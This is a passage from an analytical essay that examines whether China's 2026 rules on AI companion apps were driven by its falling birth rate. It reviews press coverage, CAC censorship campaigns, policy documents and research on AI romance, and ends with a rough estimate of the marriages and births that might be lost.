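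None of these three outlets claimed that the Chinese government itself had given the birth rate as a reason, but others soon did. On 21 July, Fisher (2026) wrote for the technology site Notebookcheck that China had acted "citing" the falling birth rate among its concerns (*China bans romantic AI chatbots amid addiction and birth rate concerns*). At about the same time, the Saudi outlet Ajel News reported that Chinese officials had voiced fears of young people choosing virtual partners over marriage and children (*AI relationships spark marriage concerns in China as new laws emerge*, 2026). It named no official and credited Asharq Bloomberg for part of its account. The Malaysian site SAYS wrote that Chinese authorities had linked the rules to efforts to raise marriage and birth rates, but gave no source (*4 Things You Need To Know About China's Crackdown On AI Companions*).

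These statements are a more serious distortion than an excitable headline, because they present an American researcher's inference about the Chinese government as the government's own announcement. The published accounts of the CAC's explanation in April mention neither marriage nor births.

The Spanish outlet Qué! reported in *China prohíbe las novias de IA que estaban afectando la natalidad* (2026) that China had forbidden its technology companies to train chatbots for romance because the chatbots were driving down the birth rate. The article adds two errors to the claim about the motive. The Measures contain no such prohibition for adults, and the article says the damage to the birth rate has already happened, while Sheehan had raised it as a future possibility.

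A search for the story in late July would have turned up a dozen headlines about babies. The Fox, Futurism and ThePrint articles all trace back to the same few sentences from Sheehan, and the others mostly repeat the claim more confidently without adding evidence.

TechRadar's headline, *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships* (2026), stayed closer to the rules. It is wrong about the ban, but the aim it gives has some support in the Measures, which bar providers from damaging users' real relationships or setting out to replace social interaction. Real relationships also include those with friends, parents and colleagues, so reading the rules as being about births requires assuming that officials were thinking chiefly of romantic relationships, wanted those to become marriages, and wanted the marriages to produce children. Each assumption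 is plausible in China, but none appears in the wording of the Measures.

### What Chinese users suspect

On 10 August, the Associated Press quoted Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in the video industry in Chengdu, in a report carried by ABC News. Song said the authorities ban any virtual app "getting women too engaged to give birth in real life". The AP said many Chinese people suspect this is one factor behind the rules, but it named only Song as holding that view.

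Song has no inside knowledge of the drafting, and her rule is wrong if taken literally, because companion apps for adults still operate. Otome games, in which mostly female players develop romances with handsome animated men, had been popular in China for several years when The Economist wrote about them in 2025. One of them, *Love and Deepspace*, took in 1.3 billion yuan (about $179 million) on Apple's system in 2024.

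But her suspicion is a reasonable reading of the government's general attitude. A young woman who hears from the state that she should marry and have children has some reason to suspect the same motive behind a rule that takes away other women's AI boyfriends. Her suspicion is evidence of how the government's birth policy has affected people's trust in its other policies, but not of what the CAC discussed.

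Song's case also shows that such a policy could achieve little with some women. She told the AP that she neither needs nor wants children and was not very attached to AI services. AI had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. She said she had needed someone experienced who could put up with her. Her case does not rule out the motive she suspects, because a government could still pursue a policy that would fail with women like her.

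Other women explain their choices more by the drawbacks of dating than by the quality of chatbots. A 21-year-old psychology student with two AI boyfriends told The New York Times that dating other people was "too troublesome", and she feared that a human boyfriend would disappoint and hurt her. Mercury Lu, 24, who works at a gaming company in Shanghai, said she had neither time nor energy to date. She said she prefers AI partners that are expressive, vulnerable and straightforward, unlike the men she meets.

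Rose Luqiu, who teaches journalism at Hong Kong Baptist University, told the newspaper that the apps offer a relatively safe place to talk and emotional support that many women struggle to get from men. *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen* makes a similar case. It mentions the housework and emotional labour that fall to women in marriage, and quotes the director of a documentary about Chinese women in AI relationships, who told Wired that "men don't have patience" the way chatbots do.

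Shen called regulating AI "treating a symptom", because women would still be lonely in big cities and would still face the same expectations of wives and mothers. That criticism holds whatever the motive for the rules was, even if officials hoped they would lead to more marriages.

Not everyone in China was suspicious of the rules. Just Security found that some parents were relieved, as their small children had been using AI companions heavily. The official reason matched these parents' own worry, so they did not need a hidden motive to make sense of the rules.

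### Experts who explain the rules without births

The AP report that quotes Song also quotes two specialists who give other explanations for the rules. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance at ERA, a nonprofit research and talent programme in Britain, pointed to a tradition in China of paternalistic regulation aimed at preventing problems. Her example of such a problem was the suicides of young Americans who had used AI companions. She thought the Measures were meant to balance the interests of providers, users and the guardians of minors.

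Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, said the Chinese government had a strong incentive to tighten its rules, especially given the psychological risks seen in the United States. She doubted the rules would hurt the companion business much, because companies were already working on alternatives. Fortune published the same report under Fu's name and added a subheading about American suicides as a possible worry for Chinese regulators. The article's best-known quotation linked the rules to birth rates, but it also included Zhang's explanation, which few of those who repeated the birth-rate claim seem to have been interested in.

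Ma and Zhang were inferring a motive from outside the government, just as Sheehan was. The AP did not report whether it had asked either of them about births, so their silence is weak evidence against the birth-rate explanation. Their own explanation has better support, because Chinese policy circles had discussed dependence and the American cases before the draft. The AP also noted that the People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper, reported in April on the harm companions could do to mental health and real-life relationships. No one in the press presented comparable evidence for the birth-rate explanation.

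Scholarly and legal analysts, including Just Security and Xin, the Fudan researcher, have also mostly explained the rules without mentioning births. Of these explanations, Xin's emphasis on social relationships fits most easily with a concern for marriage, which the Party values highly. But she was describing a general approach to regulation, and a concern for social relationships covers much more than a wish for more births.

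### The Guardian's wider list of worries

The Guardian's 26 August account was more cautious than most of the July coverage. In the passage that appears in Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy*, the newspaper wrote that the authorities increasingly worried about AI worsening existing social problems, including loneliness, unemployment and, "in the eyes of Beijing", singledom. The passage is about AI in general and presents singledom as one of several government concerns. The Guardian gave the official reasons for the Measures themselves.

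Slashdot, a technology news site that summarises articles for discussion, made the link more direct. It wrote in its introduction that officials worried that satisfying AI relationships would discourage "marriage and parenthood". The passage it quotes from The Guardian does not mention parenthood or any official who had expressed this worry.

The Guardian also reported that China's ageing population has made the government keener on AI, which it hopes will help with future labour shortages. Elderly people already ask chatbots medical questions, and young children have AI lessons at school. Liang Ge, a digital sociology lecturer at the University of Manchester, told the newspaper that the government had recognised AI companions and related applications as a vital part of citizens' everyday lives. This complicates the birth-rate explanation, because the low birth rate may give officials a reason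 to dislike AI boyfriends but also gives them a reason to want AI company for the many old people who will have few children to look after them.

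## China's birth policy and its reach into AI and online content

China recorded 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, and its population fell by 3.39 million to 1,404.89 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The birth rate of 5.63 per 1,000 people was the lowest since at least 1949, as Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) reported. The Communist Party openly wants to reverse the decline in births, but the birth-rate explanation also requires evidence that birth policy influenced the officials who regulate AI companions. The CAC's orders about online content come closest to providing that evidence.

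### A decade of falling births

China had about 18 million births in 2016, the first year after the one-child policy ended. By 2019 the number had fallen to 14.7 million, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Births dropped below ten million in 2022, recovered slightly to 9.54 million in 2024 and then fell 17 percent the next year. NewsDay's *China's demographic alarms blare as births hit historic low* (2026) described the resulting population loss as the steepest on record outside the famine of 1959 to 1961.

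Most of this decline came before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and before companion apps built on similar models spread. The one-child policy left China with fewer women of childbearing age, which Fortune names as one cause of the decline. Persuading these women to give up chatbots would not increase their number.

The total fertility rate is less certain, because the statistics bureau does not publish it every year. The 2020 census put it at 1.3. For 2024, The Economist used 1.0, while an automatically generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern-era low in 2025* (2026) gives 1.1. A projection in Asia Business Daily's *"Edgy Before the Holiday"...Crackdown Expands to Mentions of 'Non-marriage and Non-childbearing'* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at about 0.97. All of these figures are well below the roughly 2.1 that a population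 needs to replace itself without immigration, so the government faces much the same problem whichever estimate is right.

Officials care about marriage because few Chinese couples have children outside it. Marriage registrations fell to a record low of about 6.1 million in 2024 and recovered to about 6.8 million in 2025, but the longer trend is towards marrying late or not at all. More than 40 percent of city dwellers aged 25 to 29 have never married, compared with 9 percent in 2000, according to the sociologist Wang Feng in The Guardian's *'Now it's about personal happiness'* (2025). The change is clearest among educated urban women, who also feature in much of the reporting on AI boyfriends. China has almost 29 million more men than women, so officials worried about marriage rates would have particular reason to notice women who choose not to marry.

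China is also ageing. In 2025 the working-age population shrank by 6.6 million, and the number of people over 60 grew by 13 million to 323 million, or 23 percent of the population.

### Cash, preschool and matchmaking

In July 2025 the government announced a national payment of 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, backdated to January. It also made the last year of preschool free from that autumn. *China Censors Online Posts Against Having Children as Population Declines* (Zhou, 2026) reported that in December 2025 the government ended a tax exemption for condoms and oral contraceptives, exempted matchmaking agencies, and gave tax breaks to childcare and marriage-related businesses. The Epoch Times, where Zhou writes, fiercely opposes the Communist Party, but the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Arab News, also counted the childcare payments and the condom tax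 among Beijing's efforts to raise the birth rate.

China has also made it easier to marry. Since May 2025, couples have been able to register anywhere in the country without their household registration book.

Officials have also tried to make people want to marry. In October 2024 the State Council's general office told local governments to promote a culture favourable to marriage and childbearing. Some local governments have telephoned married women to ask about their pregnancy plans and promise them cash, according to foreign press reports summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Intention to Block the Spread of Low Birth Rate Trends* (2025). On 30 May 2026, 600 single people from more than 40 military units and government agencies attended a state-organised mixer in Beijing. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, lists the army, the city's women's federation and the People's Daily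 website among the organisers, and reports that the newspaper has also introduced a dating app.

The People's Daily had warned the month before that AI companions could harm mental health and real-life relationships. An editor who worked on both projects would almost certainly have noticed the connection, but the newspaper warned of harm to relationships in general.

The payments have not had the effect the government wanted, according to *China: Population sinks for fourth year in a row*, Ford's 2026 report for the German broadcaster DW. This gives the government more reason to look for other ways to raise the birth rate, which makes the birth-rate explanation a little more plausible.

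The openness of China's birth policy counts against the birth-rate explanation. A state that holds singles nights for soldiers doesn't seem embarrassed about wanting more weddings, which makes it harder to argue that officials kept quiet about this motive because it was embarrassing. They might still have hesitated in this case, since telling women that they had lost their AI boyfriends to raise the birth rate would have caused more anger than a cash payment does.

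### The regulator and "fear of marriage"

The CAC also polices what people write about marriage. In campaigns known as *Qinglang*, or "Clear and Bright", it lists types of harmful content and tells platforms to remove them. Each campaign notice applies for a limited period, usually a month or two, whereas the Measures impose ongoing duties. Platforms still take the notices seriously because the CAC can punish those that don't.

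On 19 January 2025 the CAC began a month-long campaign for the Spring Festival, when relatives question young people about their marriage plans. One heading in the notice was "inciting extreme confrontation". According to Asia Business Daily, the examples under it included urging people to oppose marriage and childbirth, or to live without either. According to Zhou, this was the CAC's first festival campaign to target such content.

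In the state newspaper China Daily, *Cyberspace body unveils drive to create better online ecosystem during holiday* (Jiang, 2025) summarised the same notice and mentioned rumours, vulgar livestreams and attacks on festival customs, but not marriage. Jiang also wrote one of the two English accounts of the CAC's reasons for the Measures in April 2026, neither of which mentions births. The earlier omission shows that the English-language state press can leave out a reference to marriage when summarising a notice, so the absence of births from those accounts is somewhat weaker evidence than it first appears.

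In September 2025 the CAC announced a two-month campaign against content that stirs up antagonism or spreads pessimism. The state broadcaster CCTV gave examples in an online commentary, Global Voices reported in *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025). One was the comment "stay single and childless for peace of mind", written under a post about a domestic conflict, which CCTV counted as inciting extreme antagonism between groups.

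A CCTV commentary has less authority than a CAC notice, but a cautious moderator would probably follow it. Marriage was a small part of this campaign. Within a week, platforms had banned four prominent influencers, and the accusations against them concerned class divisions, anxiety about education, displays of wealth and cyberbullying. Simon Luo, a Singaporean professor of public policy, warned that the campaign could backfire because the gloom came from real economic problems.

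The CAC used its plainest wording on 12 February 2026, when it announced another Spring Festival campaign. The comment period for the December draft had closed, and the CAC issued the Measures two months later. AFP's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content* (2026) quoted the CAC's main examples of malicious negativity: "inciting gender antagonism and exaggerating 'fear of marriage' and 'anxiety about childbirth'". In Zhou's fuller translation, the CAC also prohibited promoting "unhealthy values such as not getting married or having children" (Asia Business Daily has "bad values"). This time China Daily included the reference to marriage, in Jiang's *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (2026).

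The CAC widened its target within a year. Its 2025 examples concerned people who urged others not to marry, and in 2026 it added content that makes marriage seem frightening. That description could fit a complaint, a joke or a truthful account of someone's own marriage.

On 5 February, a week before the CAC announced its campaign, the Uyghur stand-up comedian Xiao Pa wrote on the social network Weibo that she had been in bed with a fever for two days. She joked that if she had a husband and children, she would be clinging to the wall to get up and cook for them. Weibo soon muted her account. According to the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, Weibo's moderators cited the campaign on 27 February and explained that she had "incited gender antagonism and had created anxiety about marriage and childbirth". Lingua Sinica reported that posts supporting her also disappeared.

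Weibo made this decision itself, much as ByteDance did when it closed Doubao's personas, so the case shows how a nervous company interpreted the notice. Weibo had reason to be nervous because the CAC had announced penalties against it in September for allegedly neglecting its duty to manage content.

The February notice also contains the CAC's most direct link between family life and AI. AFP reported that the notice singled out mass-produced AI content that exaggerates family conflicts to attract traffic, such as fights between siblings or between a wife and her mother-in-law. The CAC grouped these stories with other AI "digital slop" and objected that people churn them out for clicks, though the stories might also put some people off marriage. According to Jiang, the CAC told platforms to watch public places such as trending lists, news feeds and comment sections, which don't include private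 conversations with AI companions.

Even for this campaign, the published aim was a "festive, peaceful, and positive online atmosphere", not a higher birth rate. Chinascope's *Beijing Launches Campaign to Boost Birth Rates by Censoring Anti-Marriage Content Online* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news agency report, adds the demographic motive in its title. That motive is still an inference, but it is much safer here than for the restrictions on AI companions, because the campaign notice names marriage and childbirth as subjects.

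These campaigns are the best official evidence for the birth-rate explanation. The CAC treated the rejection of marriage as a harmful value and acted on that view while deciding what to do with the December draft. Someone there very likely noticed that an AI boyfriend might also keep a woman from marrying, so concern about births is a credible contributing motive.

They are weak evidence that births were the main motive. They show that when marriage is its subject, the CAC names marriage and childbirth in a nationwide notice, but its reported reasons for the Measures include nothing similar. The rules also let adults keep an AI boyfriend, even though Weibo punished someone that same year for a joke about cooking for a husband.

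It also isn't certain that the same people worked on the campaigns and the Measures. The CAC issued the campaign notices under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the Measures under its government name, together with four other agencies. An institution of this size may well have different staff for holiday censorship and AI regulation.

### Childbearing in the AI safety framework

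One official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, does mention AI and childbearing in the same sentence. Its second version added dependence on human-like AI to an official list of risks three months before the December draft.

TC260's warning that AI could change views on fertility is older than the concern about dependence. It appears in the first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), published on 9 September 2024, which lists "challenging traditional social order" among the ethical risks. The framework says AI may greatly change the tools and relations of production and speed up the restructuring of traditional industries, "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". The second version, published on 15 September 2025, has almost the same sentence. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes it as "upending conventional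 views on employment, childbirth, and education". The small differences are probably due to translation.

The sentence is about economic change, not romance. In it, AI changes how people work, and their ideas about jobs, children and schooling change as a result. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysed the second version, it treated the 2024 sentence as a brief, ambiguous reference to labour. A reader could stretch the sentence to cover AI partners, since someone in love with a chatbot may also come to see childbearing differently, but the drafters didn't describe that process.

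The first version's list of risks had no entry for emotional dependence. TC260 added one in 2025 but kept it separate from the sentence about childbearing. The new entry, as Jiang quotes it, warns of "social and ethical risks", which is broad enough to include fewer marriages. But the document already mentioned childbearing elsewhere, so if the drafters had regarded AI partners as a threat to births, this entry was the obvious place to say so.

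The Framework is not binding. The CAC called it a technical document in its announcement, which is translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. China's national computer emergency response centre organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the second version under the CAC's guidance, so it is some evidence of what the regulator and its advisers were worried about. Geopolitechs considered the first version useful mainly as preparation for more detailed rules.

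Such rules followed within months for emotional dependence. The Measures have no provision on views of childbearing, although that phrase had been in the Framework a year longer than the mention of emotional dependence.

The same or very similar wording has nevertheless appeared in the press argument about births. In July The News International wrote that AI romance threatened traditional social structures, "including family, fertility and employment". The list resembles the Framework's, but the Framework's sentence is about AI in general.

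Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the second version protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang was discussing AI that escapes human control, but readers could also mistake the last phrase for a reference to population policy if they saw it out of context.

### Companions in state AI policy and Chinese scholarship

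The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks above the CAC, and its AI policy has favoured emotionally responsive products for years. Dong and Wang quote its 2017 development plan, which called for intelligent assistants that can interact emotionally and understand people's needs accurately. In 2025, the council urged companies to build companion-type applications while also encouraging births through the national payment for small children.

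If senior leaders had regarded AI companionship as a serious threat to births, it would have been odd to issue an instruction to develop it faster. The officials responsible may have been thinking of company for the elderly, though the passage that Dong and Wang quote doesn't restrict the call to products for older people. Or one department may not have considered what another was doing.

Marriage does come up in Chinese legal scholarship on AI companions, as something a chatbot might damage. In her comparison of the December draft with American laws, Xin describes a Belgian man in his thirties who killed himself in 2023, after six weeks of frequent conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. He was desperately worried about the environment, and when he offered to give his life if AI would save the planet, the chatbot encouraged him. It also sent jealous, possessive messages about his marriage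 and led him to believe that his children were dead.

Xin uses the case to show where the isolation she describes can lead. She is concerned about a man and the family he already had, and that concern would justify the Measures' protection of real relationships equally well in a country with a high birth rate. She wrote the article with support from a state grant for research on AI-generated content and young people's state of mind, but the article is a scholar's interpretation, not a statement of policy.

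In her interview with Legal Affairs Reference after the Measures took effect, Xin said young people turn to AI for intimacy because of pressure, uncertainty about the future and disappointments in real relationships. These are also common explanations for why young Chinese people don't marry, but Xin did not go on to discuss births. When the interviewer asked what else regulators should attend to, she named better product design, the mechanisms of addiction and the limits on how far platforms should intervene in users' lives.

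None of these official documents ties the Measures to births. The CAC's campaign notices have force and mention childbirth, but they deal with what people post in public. The Framework mentions childbearing and AI together, but it has no legal force, and its sentence on childbearing is about economic change. So far, the link between birth policy and AI companions rests on a reasonable inference that officials saw AI partners as one more cause of people not marrying.

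### The tutoring precedent

Observers also attributed China's 2021 restrictions on private tutoring to the birth rate, and in that case an official document supported that explanation.

On 20 July 2021 the government published a decision by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council that allowed couples to have three children. Much of the decision concerned the cost of raising them, and its passage on education called for strict regulation of tutoring outside school. Four days later the authorities published the tutoring policy, known as "double reduction" because it was meant to cut both homework and tutoring. It barred companies from teaching core school subjects for profit to children in compulsory education, and much of the huge tutoring industry collapsed.

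The tutoring policy mainly cited pupils' workload and the money and effort their parents spent. Its text alone does not show that births were also a motive, but the decision on births does. There, the country's highest authorities listed tutoring among the things to fix if they wanted larger families. Births were probably not the whole motive, since the Party also objected to unequal schooling and to the money investors were making from children's education.

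The tutoring case shows that Chinese officials can pursue a birth policy through a rule that gives other reasons, so the stated aims of the Measures are not conclusive. Good evidence of such a motive would be a birth-policy document that names AI companions, as one did for tutoring. None of the press reports that attribute the Measures to the birth rate cites such a document.

Tutoring also had a more direct link to births than AI companions do. Parents constantly complained about its cost, which a couple could calculate when deciding whether to have a second child. An AI companion affects births only if its user would otherwise have found a partner, married and had a child. Even so, births did not recover after the tutoring limits, falling from 10.6 million in 2021 to 9.0 million in 2023.

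## Whether AI romance could lower marriages and births

Whether AI romance reduces births is a separate question from why the government restricted it, because officials can act on an unfounded fear. When the CAC drafted the Measures, researchers had barely begun to study how AI partners affect people's plans to marry, so any official who worried about such an effect was probably relying on the same intuition as the newspapers.

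An AI romance reduces births in China only if a single adult starts one, puts less effort into dating because of it, misses a marriage that would otherwise have happened, and has fewer children as a result. Each step in this displacement excludes some users. Some are already married, and others keep dating. Some would never have married anyway, and others will marry a few years late but have just as many children.

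The link between marriage and births is the best-supported part of the argument. Unmarried mothers in China face strong disapproval, and national rules generally reserve fertility treatment for married couples. Cohabitation has become more common, according to *The Retreat from Marriage and Childbearing in China*, but most couples still marry before having a child. A drop in marriages therefore tends to lead to fewer births soon afterwards. Births fell steeply in 2025, the year after marriages reached a record low. Part of that fall may have another cause, because 2024 was a Dragon year, which many couples consider a lucky time to have a baby.

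The evidence for the earlier links is much weaker.

### Who has an AI partner in China

Chinese surveys measure emotional reliance on AI more often than romance. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cites an April survey of people aged 18 to 40 by Tencent's research institute, which found that over 70 percent of users had formed an emotional connection with an AI companion. For subjects that were hard to talk about, 56 percent turned to AI, and only 14.4 percent preferred to confide in a person. The social network Soul reported in 2025 that close to 40 percent of young adults relied on AI every day for emotional connection, according to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*. Soul has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers AI characters to talk to.

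People can feel emotionally connected to an AI without being in a romance with it. Li Huan, a marketing consultant in Beijing, told Beijing Review (*Heart meets bot*, 2026) that he talks to an AI voice assistant for about an hour after work because he has no energy left for people. A survey would probably count him as emotionally connected, but he said nothing to suggest he considers the assistant a girlfriend.

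*Young Chinese are turning to AI chatbots for friendship and love* describes users who are closer to the people in the birth-rate headlines. Mr Zhou, 28, built an AI girlfriend inside the messaging app WeChat and said she was much cheaper than a real one, who would take time and money to win over. Ms Shuai, 29, plays an empress on Maoxiang, with an AI "minister" who calls her during the day. She often argues with her husband. Because she is already married, her AI romance cannot prevent her from marrying, but it might affect whether the couple have children or stay together.

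Ms Shuai may not be unusual. In the United States, the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* found that 15 percent of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Any estimate of AI romance's effect on marriages and births that treats all users as single will be too high.

Many users are also too young to marry. Beijing Review reported that people aged 19 and under were the largest age group among China's generative AI users, at 26.4 percent. The minimum marriage age is 20 for women and 22 for men.

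Interviews better explain why adults choose AI partners. Zhang and Li (2025) conducted 14 interviews for *The Real Her?*, a study focused on Chinese women in intimate relationships with AI. The women wanted comfort, relief from stress and an escape from social pressure. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, another study of Chinese women's AI romances, describes a culture that expects women to be gentle and submissive and men to be dominant. Many young women have come to prefer softer men. This worries the authorities, who think it may lead men to abandon their traditional roles in romance and marriage. A user can make her AI boyfriend as soft as she likes, but she already had that preference before she started using the app.

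### Whether users date less

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, is the best-known study of people with AI partners. It analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members, using a language model to classify each post by the writer's circumstances and any benefits or harms mentioned.

Only 1.1 percent of posts described replacing human relationships with AI, and 4.3 percent described avoiding real relationships. These shares could be too low, because someone posting a picture of an AI boyfriend has no reason to discuss dating. Members may also play down problems in a community that outsiders mock. The researchers repeated the classification with a second model, and its results matched the first model's only moderately well.

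The study's most quoted figure, from its summary of results, is that 72.1 percent of users are single. But according to the detailed results, this group also includes everyone who did not mention a human partner, so the true share of single people could be much lower.

ThePrint made a larger mistake when it reported that 93.5 percent of users had formed their bond by accident. An unintended start, often while using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, was described in 10.2 percent of the posts, and a deliberate search for a companion in 6.5 percent. The rest did not explain how the relationship began. Among the posts that did, about six in ten described an accident. ThePrint seems to have subtracted 6.5 from 100 and counted all the others as accidents.

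Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, asked about dating more directly in interviews with 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most of them also shared key moments from their chats. Some had lost interest in human partners. A 23-year-old woman said that talking to her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". A man who used Grok as his "perfect model" found that it made other people's faults easier to notice. Another woman's AI boyfriend was a multimillionaire with a sports car, and for a while she thought it might be easy to find a real person like him.

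Other participants thought the experience had prepared them for human relationships. One woman described her AI relationship as a trial run. Her companion kept telling her that she was funny and should talk to people, and she made friends at college she might otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. A man whose former girlfriend had not liked him talking to anyone said his AI companion had made him a better boyfriend for the future. A third participant said she had become more patient when other people were angry but worse at comforting them. The study documents these experiences, but with 16 volunteers it cannot show how common they are.

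The most relevant participant for China was a 20-year-old woman who used Maoxiang. She had never had a boyfriend or even a teenage crush, and said her AI companion had taught her what it was to love someone. She doubted that any man could match it. But she said she could probably accept whatever marriage her family arranged, even a loveless one, provided it did not harm her. The AI had reduced her need for romance without putting her off marriage, and may have made an arranged marriage easier to accept.

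A large Chinese survey also gives some reason to doubt that AI mainly replaces romantic partners. For Soul App's *2026 Social Trends Report*, Soul and researchers at Fudan University asked 9,812 Soul users in late 2025 with whom they would rather share their feelings. The share choosing a romantic partner was 5.7 percentage points higher than in the previous year's survey, and the share choosing AI was 5.4 points higher. The share choosing parents also rose, while the shares choosing friends, classmates, colleagues and online acquaintances all fell. If AI were mainly replacing partners, the share choosing partners should have fallen. But Soul may not have surveyed the same people both times, and its users, 64 percent of them men in this sample, are not typical of young people in China.

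AI can also help people court each other. In a separate Soul survey of university students, 62.7 percent said they used AI to handle real social situations, most often to find the right words or choose a gift. One Soul user said an AI corrected his mistakes while he was pursuing a woman, and called it his true military adviser.

### The wish to marry

The study most relevant to marriage in China predates most of today's companion apps. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey by Jia-Lin Zhao and colleagues of 503 Chinese people who had been in a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. The researchers started with players of romance games such as *Light and Night* and asked them to recruit others. Between December 2023 and February 2024, participants answered questions about how much time they spent with the character, how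 the relationship felt and whether they intended to marry a real person.

Zhao and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the character felt closer to it and found the relationship more authentic. Both feelings were associated with a weaker intention to marry, and the association with closeness was stronger among men. But people who spent more time with the character also tended to report more enjoyment and a feeling of competence, which were associated with more favourable attitudes to marriage and feeling more able to achieve it. Players who were more immersed in the game were also more likely to endorse traditional expectations about marriage, perhaps because the games follow conventional love stories. The researchers had expected immersion to detach players from social norms.

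These are correlations from a single survey. People may have felt closer to their virtual partners because they did not want to marry. Everyone in the sample had a virtual romance, so the study cannot show whether such people are less keen on marriage than others. A chatbot that remembers two years of conversation and can respond to anything also differs from a scripted game character, and its effect could be stronger in either direction.

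The study also measured only intentions. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chen and Hiniker followed people long enough to find out who married or had children.

### Selection and displacement

Suppose a survey found that Chinese adults with AI partners were half as likely to marry as other adults of the same age. Displacement could explain this if the AI partners were keeping people from dating. Selection could explain it just as well if people who already had little interest in marriage, or little chance of it, were more likely to choose an AI partner. Taking away the chatbots would lead to more marriages if displacement were at work, but not if selection explained the whole difference.

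Many people who use AI companions were probably already less likely to marry or have children. According to *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance*, research on adolescents and students often links using AI for companionship to loneliness, depression and a sense of having little support from other people. *Factors influencing single young adults' intentions to accept AI virtual companion apps* attributes the loneliness of single young adults partly to city life and limited offline contact. Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu who wants no children, said nothing to the AP that suggests a chatbot had changed her mind.

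Reluctance to marry is also common among people in general. When Soul asked its users which description came closest to their ideal life, only 12.9 percent chose marriage, children and a happy family. The most popular answer was freedom to enjoy their own interests, at 33.7 percent, followed by enough money to buy whatever they wanted. Respondents appear to have chosen one answer each, so many who chose something else may still hope to marry. But someone who puts freedom first and already plans to live without a spouse may find an AI partner convenient.

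The headline of The Washington Post's *Young people in China have a new alternative to marriage and babies* (2026) has the same problem. The article is about AI pets, furry gadgets that talk to their owners. An owner without children may have decided not to have any long before buying the pet.

Many of the Reddit users in the MIT study had not been looking for a companion, which counts against the simplest version of selection, in which people give up on dating and then look for a chatbot. They may still have differed from other people beforehand, for instance by having more free evenings to talk to ChatGPT, but displacement is more plausible than it would be if they had deliberately sought a companion.

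Selection and displacement can also work together. A lonely man may turn to an AI because dating has gone badly, then feel comforted enough to stop trying. To measure displacement, researchers would need to know how likely he was to find a partner before he started using the AI. They could follow a large group of single people for several years, or randomly offer AI companions to some of them. They could also compare people who lost an AI partner on Doubao in the July 2026 closures with similar people whose companions on other apps remained available. This comparison would probably understate any effect, since some Doubao users quickly moved to those other apps.

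### A worked estimate

Even without such a study, a rough calculation can show how large the effect might be. The number of marriages lost in a year equals the number of users in China, multiplied by the share who use AI for romance, the share of those who are single and of marrying age, their yearly chance of marrying without AI, and the share of those marriages that AI prevents.

The low case starts with the two leading companion apps' combined total of 3.3 million monthly users on Apple devices in February 2025. Maoxiang had 2.2 million and Xingye had 1.1 million, according to The Economist. The total leaves out people who used the apps on Android phones and users of general assistants such as Doubao. The high case starts with the 602 million people in China who used generative AI at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges*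 (2026).

The share of users assumed to be in AI romances should fit the group being counted. *Human 2.0?*, a research review, reports that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. That share is reasonable for companion apps, but applying it to all generative AI users in China would mean that 301 million people had a romantic relationship with a chatbot. A British and American survey reported in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) is a better guide for this larger group. Fewer than 10 percent of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher share. If half of those bonds are romantic, the share is about 5 percent. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) gives some support for this split, reporting that romance and companionship each accounted for about 46 percent of the discussion in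 970 Reddit posts focused on relationships with bots.

The remaining values are assumptions. Both cases use half as the share of users who are single and old enough to marry, rounded from the roughly 53 percent left after removing users under 20 and applying the MIT study's 72.1 percent. About 6.8 million couples, or 13.6 million people, married in 2025. The yearly chance of marrying would be 5 percent in a pool of about 270 million single people and 10 percent in a pool half that size. For the share of marriages prevented, the low case uses 1 percent, close to the share of posts in the MIT study that described AI replacing human relationships. The high case uses 10 percent, more than double the share that described avoiding human relationships.

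| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Users in China | 3.3 million | 602 million |
| Share in romantic use | 50% (from Replika) | 5% (assumed) |
| Share single and of marrying age | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Yearly chance of marrying without AI | 5% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |
| Share of those marriages prevented | 1% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |
| **Marriages lost per year** | **about 410** | **about 150,000** |
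| **Births lost per year** | **about 540** | **about 195,000** |
| Compared with births in 2025 | less than 0.01% | about 2.5% |

In the high case, 30 million people are in an AI romance, and 15 million of them are single and of marrying age. About 1.5 million of those single people would otherwise have married within the year, and AI prevents a tenth of those marriages. That is about 150,000 marriages, or about 2 percent of the number registered in 2025.

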